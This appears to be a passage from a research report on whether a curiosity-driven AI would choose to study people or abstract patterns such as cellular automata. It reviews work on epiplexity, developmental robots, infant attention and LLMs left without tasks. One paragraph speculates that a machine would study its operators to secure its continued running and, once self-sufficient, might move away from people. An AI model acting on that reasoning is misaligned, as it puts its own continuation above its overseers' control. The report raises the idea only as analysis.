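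The Sun's energy output is enormous, but it scores low because its mass is so large relative to that output. Society scores high because the calculation takes the fuel people burn for transport, heating and industry and divides it by the mass of their bodies.

But a kilogram of firewood that burns up in an hour releases over 4,000 watts, so an agent that tried to maximise energy rate density would score higher by lighting fires than by reading. A processor that uses 700 watts and weighs 2 kilograms with its cooling scores 350 watts per kilogram, whether it is running Rule 110, checking proofs or simulating a parliament. The rule and the proofs have no mass and therefore no score, and a history book on a shelf scores zero.

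### Structure in text, chess and pictures

Epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited time can extract, comes much closer to what a curious agent could gain. Finzi and colleagues measured it for web pages, chess games from the website Lichess, and small greyscale pictures. They used 5 billion characters or pixels of each, networks of up to 160 million parameters, and a budget of 6×10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The web pages contained the most structure, followed by the chess games and then the pictures. The pictures contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was effectively random to the networks, because nobody can predict the exact brightness of every pixel. Even in the text, structure was only a tiny fraction of the total information.

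For larger amounts of data, they used formulas that other researchers had fitted to the training of large models. In these formulas, if model size isn't a constraint, a network's error after D tokens (short pieces of data, such as parts of words) is still above its lowest possible level by (D₀/D)^β. The constants D₀ and β depend on the kind of data. The area between such a curve and its final level, the rough estimate of epiplexity, is then:

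S = ∫₀ᴰ [(D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β] du = (β/(1−β)) · D₀^β · D^(1−β).

Since β is less than 1, S grows without limit as the data grow. Putting their constants into the formula gives these amounts for a trillion tokens and unlimited computation:

| Data | β | Structure in billions of bits | Growth if there is ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 90 | 5.2 times |
| Pictures, coded by a network first | 0.560 | 14 | 2.8 times |
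| Video, coded by a network first | 0.718 | 7.5 | 1.9 times |
| Pictures, as raw pixels | 0.399 | 5 | 4.0 times |

Text may therefore also be an endless supply of learnable structure, and its structure grows much faster than the logarithm in Finzi and colleagues' proof. But the rate of learning still falls, from about 0.06 bits of structure per token after a trillion tokens to about 0.03 after ten trillion. The formula also assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the tested range and that people keep writing.

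The estimates have weaknesses. The error-curve method used for the table usually gives figures several times larger than the more rigorous method used for the 5 billion characters and pixels. *Requential Coding* (2026), which introduced the more rigorous method, notes that the method's total never falls when a network forgets something. The total can therefore include structure that the network learned and then lost.

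### A record of people

Text ranks first in these measurements, but text isn't the same as human affairs. Web pages also describe planets, proteins and the Game of Life. An agent that watched people through a camera would receive data more like video, which has less than a tenth of the structure of text in the table. An agent rewarded for epiplexity might therefore prefer reading about people to watching them.

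Estimates of structure depend on the data's format as well as its subject. Encoding pictures before training nearly tripled their estimated structure. Finzi and colleagues also trained one network on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The first network could work out the position by following the moves. The second had to infer which moves might have led to it, and learned more structure. It was also more accurate after further training on judging positions. No single figure therefore describes how much structure there is in chess.

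Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison of human affairs with technical subjects in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained identical networks on 15 billion tokens from each of five sources. General web pages had the most structure, scientific papers from arXiv and program code from GitHub had the least, and medical papers and Wikipedia were in between. This somewhat supports the idea that everyday human writing offers more to learn than mathematics. But scientific papers usually leave out the steps that led to a proof, and an agent doing mathematics could learn from those steps too.

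Some correspondence between people seems to offer little to learn. When Su and colleagues fitted curves to many sources at once, the network's error hardly fell on three of them: generated mathematics problems, the emails of the energy company Enron, and chat messages between users of the Ubuntu operating system. The emails and chat messages may have been mostly random to the network, or it may have already learned their regularities from the other sources. In either case, they weren't a rich source of further learning, even though people wrote them.

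Su and colleagues also tried using epiplexity as a reward. One language model wrote text, a second trained on it, and the first was rewarded for how much the second improved on a sample of everything written so far. Both started as copies of GPT-2, an early language model trained on web pages. The writing stayed fairly close to ordinary language, but it drifted towards noise when the reward was based only on the newest batch of text.

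This agent was rewarded for something close to learning progress, and it didn't turn to abstract patterns. But it began with a strong social prior, and training changed it only in small steps. When Su and colleagues started both models from random weights instead, training with the reward made practically no difference to the second model's scores on language tests. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the reward can preserve an interest in human language than that it can create one.

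None of these measurements compares text with automata fairly. Finzi and colleagues estimated the structure in both, but they used 250 million tokens for each automaton and 5 billion for text, and much smaller networks for the automata. An automaton can also produce any number of tokens, so a fair comparison would have to hold compute fixed.

### Automata as preparation for language

Another way to compare sources, given the same effort, is by how much each helps with something else. A discovery about one glider may be useless outside Rule 110, while learning to follow a long chain of cause and effect could help with many subjects. If knowledge is valued by its use elsewhere, one might expect automata to rank far below text.

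Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, found the opposite in one important case. They briefly trained language models on automata before the usual training on text. Each automaton is a 12 by 12 grid of cells with ten possible states, and its rule is a small random neural network. The rule changes with each run, so the model must infer it from the earlier rows to predict the next one. They discarded runs that an ordinary file compressor could shrink by half or more because these were too simple.

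Preparation on automata worked better than preparation on ordinary text with the same number of tokens, training steps and arithmetic operations. They then compared 164 million tokens from automata with 1.6 billion tokens of text. The model that started with automata still learned 1.4 times as fast and ended with 5% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. That difference is about 0.07 bits per token.

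Lee and colleagues suggest that when a model starts with text, much of its training goes into learning shallow regularities, such as which words often occur together. An automaton's output has no such clues, so the model has to learn the general skill of finding a rule in what it has just seen. In line with this, they found most of the benefit in the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones.

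The result doesn't mean that automata can replace text, because every model went on to train on about 9 billion tokens of text in this comparison. The experiment measured the value of adding a small amount of automaton training to that text. A few automata add something new, whereas more text would add little variety. The benefit levelled off with more automaton training for automata with ten or fifteen states, but for those with two states it was still growing at the largest amount tested. An agent rewarded for getting better at language might therefore study automata for a while and then move on to text.

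The kind of automaton matters too. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network on each of many simple rules like Rule 110. They then froze each network, trained new input and output layers for it, and tested it on visual puzzles and on predicting chess moves. Networks trained on uniform or repetitive rules generally did worse than those trained on complex or chaotic ones. The complex rules, which produce structures such as gliders, gave the best results for chess. Some of the most chaotic rules, including 105 and 150, gave poor results on the harder tasks. An agent that valued automata for their use elsewhere would avoid the dullest and the most random ones but still have a reason to study the rest.

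### Curiosity weighted by future need

Psychologists have a theory of curiosity that puts this weighting into a formula. Rachit Dubey and Thomas Griffiths argue in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity Through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020) that people are curious about whatever will best improve their ability to respond to what they meet later. Let p be the probability that the learner will need to know about a subject, and h the amount of past exposure to it. In a simple version, the learner's confidence about the subject is 1 − e^(−h), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The value of all the learner's knowledge is the sum of p · (1 − e^(−h)) over all subjects. The benefit of a little more exposure to one subject, and so the curiosity about it, is

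p · e^(−h).

This can explain why people sometimes prefer what is new and sometimes what is moderately familiar. It depends on how future need is related to past exposure:

| Past exposure (h) | Curiosity if need is the same for every subject | Curiosity if need is proportional to past exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In the middle column, p is 1 for every subject, so the newest subject is always the most attractive. In the last column, p is proportional to h (the figures leave out the constant factor that keeps p below 1), and the most attractive subject is one the learner has met a few times. Dubey and Griffiths confirmed in experiments that people's curiosity depends on the environment in roughly this way.

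Need-weighted curiosity looks promising for a machine among people, because it will have to deal with their requests every day and may never need to know what happens when two gliders collide. But if the machine estimates future need from past exposure, as in the last column, and has seen only automata, it will have no curiosity about people. It would first have to meet them, or its designers would have to tell it that it is going to.

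### Who chooses the tasks?

Weighting knowledge by its use elsewhere requires choosing what counts as "elsewhere". Lee and colleagues judged their automata by how well training on them prepared models to predict human writing and code. If they had tested the models on predicting other automata, training on text would surely have looked much worse. The choice changed the result even among human texts, since fairly complex automata were best for web pages and simpler ones were best for code.

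The effect of this choice is even clearer in Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates artificial training data, and kept a new version only if it better prepared a small network for a particular set of texts. They compared the results with artificial data that other researchers had designed by hand. The figures show the network's perplexity after it had trained on the texts themselves, so lower is better:

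| Preparation | Wikipedia articles | Short stories | Python files | Python functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 2.93 | 3.20 | 5.51 |
| Published artificial data | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.39 | 4.77 |
| Optimised program | 5.28 | 2.81 | 3.21 | 4.00 |

The published data helped with Python functions but made no difference or did slight harm with the other three. It would score highly on a measure based on Python functions, but worse than no preparation on one based on Wikipedia.

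The choice isn't completely arbitrary, because some knowledge is useful almost everywhere. Gu and colleagues found that a program optimised for one kind of text also helped with others. On a puzzle about rearranging blocks, a program developed without access to the puzzle did as well as one developed for it. Su and colleagues found that networks trained on data with more structure did better on tests they had not been trained for, although the study compared only five sources and all the tests were in English. But Lee and colleagues found the same kind of usefulness in automata. Skills that help with almost every subject can come from almost any sufficiently rich subject, so they give an agent no particular reason to study people.

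One could try to avoid choosing by counting every possible task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did something similar in 2007 by defining intelligence as average performance across all computable environments. An average over infinitely many environments needs weights, so they gave each environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 200-bit program then counts 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ times as much as one with a 10,000-bit program. Simple automata have some of the shortest programs. Unless human society also has a very short program, a measure meant to include everything would give it almost no weight.

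Herrmann and Schmidhuber take "elsewhere" to be the agent's own past. They treat interest as a relation between an object and a learner, measured by how much the learner could compress the object together with its stored experience. By this measure, an object is most interesting when it reveals a shorter description of what the learner already knows, or when existing knowledge makes the object much easier to describe. The formula doesn't mention people, but an agent with years of human conversation in its memory could gain a great deal from a book on psychology, while one with years of Rule 110 in its memory would gain more from a catalogue of gliders.

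With this measure, as with need-weighted curiosity, the agent's surroundings determine which subjects are important, instead of a designer's list. This can be a reasonable way to direct an agent towards people. A machine on Earth depends on people for electricity, repairs and permission to keep running, so it would have to understand them to predict its own future. But this gives it much more reason to study power companies and its own operators than to study poetry. Its reason to study people also weakens as it becomes able to look after itself. If it could then choose its own surroundings, it could move to a place where it needed to know only about automata.

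## Whether learners turn to people without being built to

If people were the best thing around to learn from, a curious machine could seek them out without a formula that ranks them first. People's behavior is complicated but not random, and it changes in response to whoever is watching. Several research groups have built agents with no reward for company and tested whether they turned to others anyway. Psychologists have similarly asked whether babies' interest in people grows out of learning or is present from birth.

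### A robot that called to another robot

The oldest experiments come from Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, hit things with a front leg, crouch to bite and make sounds. It could detect an object in view, something in its mouth, something swinging in front of its nose, and the pitch and length of any sound. The researchers did not program in what any of these signals meant. The robot could reach an elephant ear to bite and a hanging toy to hit. A second AIBO, running a fixed program, stood out of reach. Whenever the first robot looked at the second while making a sound, the second robot repeated the sound at a lower pitch.

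The first robot's only reward was learning progress. Its program sorted experiences into regions, such as biting while looking left, and trained a separate predictor for each. For every region, it compared the average of the latest 26 prediction errors with the same average from 15 predictions earlier. If the average fell from 0.40 to 0.25 in one region and stayed at 0.60 in another, progress would be 0.15 in the first and zero in the second, even though the second is harder to predict. The robot chose the action with the most expected progress about two thirds of the time and a random one otherwise.

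Over about half a day, the robot went from moving randomly to practising one ability at a time, such as biting in every direction. It then began to bite the ear and hit the toy. Finally, it made sounds at the second robot and listened to the replies. Most runs followed roughly this order, though no two were identical.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, ran a version with toys and no second robot. In all 200 simulated runs, the robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the bitable toy, and in 78% it went through a similar period of hitting the other toy. Only 34% of the runs followed the full sequence of stages they tested for, so the order is only a tendency.

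The robot's interest in its companion was barely social. Oudeyer and Kaplan explain that it turned to sounds last because they were harder to learn about. Pitch and length vary continuously, while the sensors for biting and hitting only give a yes or no. A xylophone in the same place might have interested the robot just as much. They also admit that they designed the robot and its surroundings to make communication special, and they call the experiment a metaphor rather than a model of child development. The companion's echoes were also easy to master, and the robot would presumably have lost interest once it could predict them.

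They do offer a reason why real people might hold a learner's attention for longer. Parents simplify their speech for babies and make new demands as the child improves, so the child keeps meeting things slightly beyond its current abilities. Rule 110 doesn't adjust to the learner. But a program that generates puzzles can adjust their difficulty too, so people have this advantage only over patterns that don't adapt.

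### Watching things that move like animals

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, tested a simulated agent that could only look. It stood in the middle of a room and turned to face one of four corners, each containing one or two plain spheres. In one version, the spheres in one corner stayed still, those in another moved back and forth, those in a third moved at random, and those in the fourth behaved like animals or people, for example by chasing each other, visiting objects in turn, copying each other's path after a delay, or hiding when the agent looked at them. In a harder version, three of the four corners contained random motion.

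The agent's reward was the difference between the errors of an old and a new copy of its predictor. After each update, the program also moved the old copy slightly towards the new one:

old ← 0.9995 · old + 0.0005 · new.

The old copy therefore lags about 2,000 updates behind, far enough for slow improvement to show. Kim and colleagues call this reward γ-Progress. They compared it with δ-Progress, which uses the copy from just one update earlier. With δ-Progress, the two copies were often too alike to give a useful signal, and the agent usually watched all the corners about equally.

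With γ-Progress, the agent spent much more time on the lifelike spheres than on the others. By Kim and colleagues' measure, its final predictions of them were on average 7.8 times as good as those of an agent that looked around at random, and 13.8 times as good in the room with three noisy corners. But its attention typically peaked early and then fell as its predictions became accurate. Schmidhuber expects the same pattern on a much larger scale, with machines first fascinated by people and later bored.

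Kim and colleagues gave the agent the positions of the spheres directly, so it didn't have to find them in an image. They also specified in advance which spheres affected one another, and gave the agent a separate predictor for each of these groups. They had first tried a single predictor for everything, and it failed. The agent therefore had a built-in advantage in learning about lifelike things, even though it had no built-in preference for watching them.

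The lifelike spheres were also the only things in the room that were both complicated and learnable, and the play mat in Paris offered nothing more complex than an echo. Neither experiment included an endless abstract alternative. If one corner had shown gliders colliding on a large grid, the same reward might well have kept the agent there. The experiments support the claim that learning progress leads an agent away from noise and repetition, but this favors people only where nothing else is as rich as they are.

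### Later experiments with less encouraging results

*Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (Doyle, Shader and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same Stanford group, places a simulated infant with two arms in a room with two balls and a caregiver that can play. The caregiver only watches until the infant points at something for five time steps in a row. Then, depending on where the infant pointed, the caregiver plays hide and seek, rolls a ball to the infant, or throws a ball around and chases it.

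The table compares the rewards in both rooms. Novelty rewards unfamiliar observations, and disagreement rewards situations where several predictions differ. The first two columns count failures in eight tests with different lifelike behaviours. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the infant triggered a game.

| Reward | Spheres: watched them indifferently | Spheres: stuck on noise | Caregiver: started a game |
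|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 0 | 0 | 14% |
| δ-Progress | 7 | 0 | 42% |
| Novelty | 2 | 4 | 91% |
| Disagreement | 0 | 7 | 87% |
| Prediction error | 0 | 8 | 73% |
| None, random actions | 8 | 0 | 39% |

The learning-progress reward did best with the spheres but worst with the caregiver, below even random movement. One likely reason is that the spheres moved whether or not the agent did anything, while the infant had to discover that pointing starts a game. An estimate of progress tells the agent nothing about things it has never tried, whereas a novelty reward pushes it to try them. The caregiver's room also had no source of pure noise like the random spheres, so a novelty reward was less likely to mislead the agent. With only three runs for each reward, the exact percentages may not mean much. But an agent rewarded for learning progress can evidently share a room with a willing caregiver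 and mostly fail to start a game.

*Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023) reports a more social result from a cruder reward, one for unpredictable experiences. Newborn fish and simulated fish grew up in the same visual surroundings, and both came to prefer familiar groupmates. The simulated fish did so because other fish were the most unpredictable things in view. Their learning had to stop after a certain period, because otherwise they would keep looking for unpredictable experiences and probably wouldn't develop the preference. They would presumably have been more attracted to a television showing static than to other fish, since static is harder to predict.

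*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) studies the question in a very simple setting. Two agents move along a circle and feel a buzz when they meet something, which can be the other agent, a fixed object, or the other agent's "shadow". The shadow moves exactly as the other agent does, but that agent feels no buzz when its shadow is met. The curiosity reward is highest when a confident prediction turns out wrong, which is meant to resemble a scientist trying to refute a theory. This differs from a reward for learning progress. The agents briefly preferred each other early in training, but the preference then disappeared.

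Fernando and colleagues explain that every predictor has limits, so an agent can always find a way to surprise itself, even with a fixed object. This resembles the worry about Rule 110, but it arises even in a world with almost nothing in it. An agent rewarded for learning progress would eventually give up on surprises that taught it nothing, but it too might get more reward from exploring the limits of its predictor than from its neighbour.

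Other rewards did bring the agents together. One was for copying the pattern of buzzes an agent had just felt and for having its own pattern copied. Another was for influencing the other agent and being influenced by it. This was measured by how well an agent's recent actions predicted what it felt next, and how well what it had recently felt predicted its next actions. An agent usually can't get these rewards from an object that doesn't respond, so they are a kind of social prior, even though the formulas contain nothing about faces or speech. But they may not be specific to people, since the AIBO that echoed sounds could probably have provided the first reward.

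### Learning progress in people and infants

People seem to follow learning progress when they choose what to study. In an experiment that Alexandr Ten and colleagues reported in 2021, 382 people chose freely among four games in which they guessed what foods families of monsters liked. The games varied in difficulty, and one was random, so nobody could learn it. Participants avoided games they found easy, and the models that best predicted their choices included both recent improvement and the share of correct answers. The study inspired the Learning Progress Monitoring method of Hou and colleagues.

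In 2020, Francesco Poli and colleagues reported a study in which eight-month-olds watched shapes appear at different places on a screen, more predictably in some sequences than in others. They used a model of an ideal learner to calculate how much each appearance should change the infant's expectations. Infants tended to keep watching while there was a lot to learn and to look away when there was little. Celeste Kidd and colleagues had earlier found that infants lose interest in events that are either very predictable or very surprising.

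Learning progress doesn't fully explain human curiosity, and a later study by Poli and colleagues suggests that novelty contributes too. More importantly, these experiments tested how people and infants divide their attention among monsters and shapes presented by a researcher, so they don't show that a baby watches its mother because it learns quickly from her.

### What newborns prefer

A preference for faces minutes after birth can't come from past progress in learning about them, because the baby has had no time to make any. In 1975, Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving drawing of a face than one with scrambled features. Mark Johnson and colleagues largely reproduced the result in 1991 and found that this tracking fades in the second month.

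In the same year, John Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms. One operates from birth, probably below the cortex, and turns the eyes towards anything with dark patches arranged like two eyes and a mouth. The other learns about faces from what the first brings into view. Byrnes relies on this theory in *Two Subsystems* when he suggests that a brain-like AI may need a similar drive early in training.

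Psychologists still disagree about how specific the first mechanism is. Francesca Simion and colleagues found that newborns also prefer patterns that don't resemble faces, as long as most of the elements are in the upper half. But in 2005, Teresa Farroni and colleagues found that newborns preferred a face-like drawing only when its patches were darker than their surroundings, as eyes and mouths usually are, which a general preference for top-heavy patterns doesn't explain. In 2019, Marco Buiatti and colleagues recorded brain activity in ten newborns and found signs that the cortex already responds to face-like patterns, so the mechanism may not lie entirely below the cortex.

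Studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces have had conflicting results. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that such monkeys preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects the first time they saw faces. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues found that a few monkeys raised by masked keepers looked mostly at hands instead, and did not develop the brain areas that normally specialise in faces. The keepers had fed and held these monkeys with their hands, so the result is much what one would expect if monkeys learn from experience what is worth watching.

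The evidence on speech is harder to interpret, because a fetus can hear. Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker found in 2007 that babies one to four days old sucked harder to hear speech than artificial sounds with similar timing and pitch. But in their 2010 study with other colleagues, newborns listened to rhesus monkey calls as readily as to speech, and only three-month-olds preferred speech. Byrnes holds that the brainstem directs attention to speech sounds, citing a discussion by Reynolds (2026). If it does, its filter seems to be broad at birth, and experience narrows it.

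Larger studies have not confirmed every early sign of social interest. Fernando and colleagues mention that babies less than an hour old try to copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. But Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 infants through their first nine weeks and reported in 2016 that none of the gestures they tested was reliably imitated. There is better evidence that older infants prefer speech addressed to babies over speech addressed to adults. In 2020, 67 laboratories confirmed this with 2,329 infants, although the effect was smaller than earlier studies had suggested.

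Children who are blind from birth never see a face, and deaf children may never hear speech, but both still form close relationships with people. So no single inborn detector, such as one for faces or speech, can be essential, even if it exists. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language often invent their own system of signs. Fernando and colleagues take this as evidence of an inborn drive to communicate, but concede that the children live among people who already use language. Blind and deaf children still have touch, other senses and adults who work hard to reach them, so they don't show what a learner with no social bias would do.

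If a bias is needed, it can be very simple. An Asterisk essay about Byrnes's theory describes a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that starts with a built-in detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The things that cause movement are mostly hands, so the model can use the detector's output to learn to recognise hands. If it also has a face detector, it can learn to tell where somebody is looking, because people usually look at what their hands are doing. The model can therefore gain a fairly sophisticated piece of social knowledge from two crude detectors, but only if its video shows people.

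### The evidence from autism

Some researchers have treated autism as a natural test of what happens when children are less drawn to people. According to the social motivation theory, which Coralie Chevallier and colleagues set out in 2012, autistic children find social contact less rewarding from early in life, so they pay less attention to people, get less practice and learn less about them. If this is right, human social learning depends partly on a dedicated motive, and general curiosity doesn't fully replace it. Kim and colleagues speculate that autism may partly reflect differences in how children direct their own learning.

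Measurements of gaze give the theory only partial support. Warren Jones and Ami Klin found in 2013 that infants who later received an autism diagnosis looked at eyes about as much as other infants at two months, but looked at them less by six months. This decline doesn't fit a simple picture of a missing newborn reflex. Genes still seem to matter, since John Constantino and colleagues found in 2017 that identical twins were far more alike than fraternal twins in how much they looked at eyes in videos.

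Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar objected in 2019 that the theory confuses seeming uninterested in people with being uninterested. They examined four behaviours often read as a lack of interest: little eye contact, little pointing, repetitive movements and repeating other people's words. Each has other explanations. Some autistic people, for example, say that eye contact is painful or that they listen better without it. Many say they strongly want friendship and want others to understand them. Jaswal and Akhtar add that the misreading does harm because people make less effort with an autistic child they believe is uninterested, which gives the child fewer chances to connect.

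First-person reports can't show what a six-month-old finds rewarding, and people who can give such reports may not speak for every autistic person. But gaze is an equally uncertain measure, since an infant may look away from something because it is too intense. Brain imaging hasn't settled the matter either. In 2018, Caitlin Clements and colleagues combined the results of 13 studies and found that autistic people responded unusually to both social rewards and rewards such as money, which suggests a difference that isn't specific to people.

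Little follows from this about a machine without any social prior. Autistic people are interested in others, and they grow up in families and among speakers of a language. Even if the social motivation theory is right that their social motive is weaker, they don't ignore human affairs.

### Language models with nothing to do

Unlike the robot on the play mat, a language model starts with a strong social prior from its training on human text. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each without giving them a task. He told each model that it was made for continuous exploration and could do what it wanted. It could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the model wrote itself a private note for the next.

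The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven, including all the runs of GPT-5 and o3, the model set itself a project and worked through it. In one o3 run, the model began with ant colonies, proposed an algorithm in which ants also leave a scent that repels others, and wrote a program to test it, though it couldn't run the program. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Gemini predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the remaining seven, including all three runs of Claude Opus, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature.

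In one of the Opus runs, the model came across the main temptation this report considers, a source of endless learnable patterns. After discussing whether a ship is still the same ship once all its planks have been replaced, it took up Conway's Game of Life and then Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It didn't stay with either. It used the Game of Life as a comparison for its own intentions, and it moved on to theories of consciousness when the operator questioned the link to Gödel. But the model couldn't run an automaton, so it never had a stream of new patterns to become absorbed in.

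The models took their ideas from human culture, but none made human behaviour, institutions or history its main subject in the three runs that Szeider describes in detail. They also differed in how often they contacted the operator, the only person available. Claude Sonnet sent an average of 8.3 messages per run and o3 sent 0.7. So a strong social prior can give a model human topics to draw on without leading it to choose people as its main subject.

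Some of the results may come from the set-up. The instructions told each model that it existed in cycles and had memories that lasted between them, which could easily lead it to reflect on its own existence. Szeider also kept the randomness of the models' word choices low, which makes repeated runs of the same model more alike. But Anthropic reported similar behavior under other conditions in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely with each other, they nearly always came to discuss consciousness and often went on to spiritual themes.

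Szeider thinks the behaviour most plausibly reflects the models' training on human text. It isn't curiosity in the sense of a reward for learning, since no reward depended on whether there was more to learn about a subject. The models' parameters also didn't change during the runs, so they learned nothing apart from their notes. If a model had stayed with the Game of Life for all ten cycles, that wouldn't have been evidence that the game is a sink for an agent rewarded for learning progress. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which studies a language model that sets its own tasks, similarly distinguishes curiosity rewards, which usually apply to single actions, from a language model's ability to write down a whole goal in words.

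Adding a real curiosity reward to such a model could push it toward people or away from them. What it has read makes many human subjects accessible from the start, so it would make progress on a court case or a novel where an untrained agent would find only noise. But it has also already done its fastest learning about people. It has read far less about any particular automaton, so an automaton rule it has never seen might offer faster progress than another million conversations. Human text also gives the model a reason to think people matter, but a reward for learning progress depends only on what the model has left to learn.
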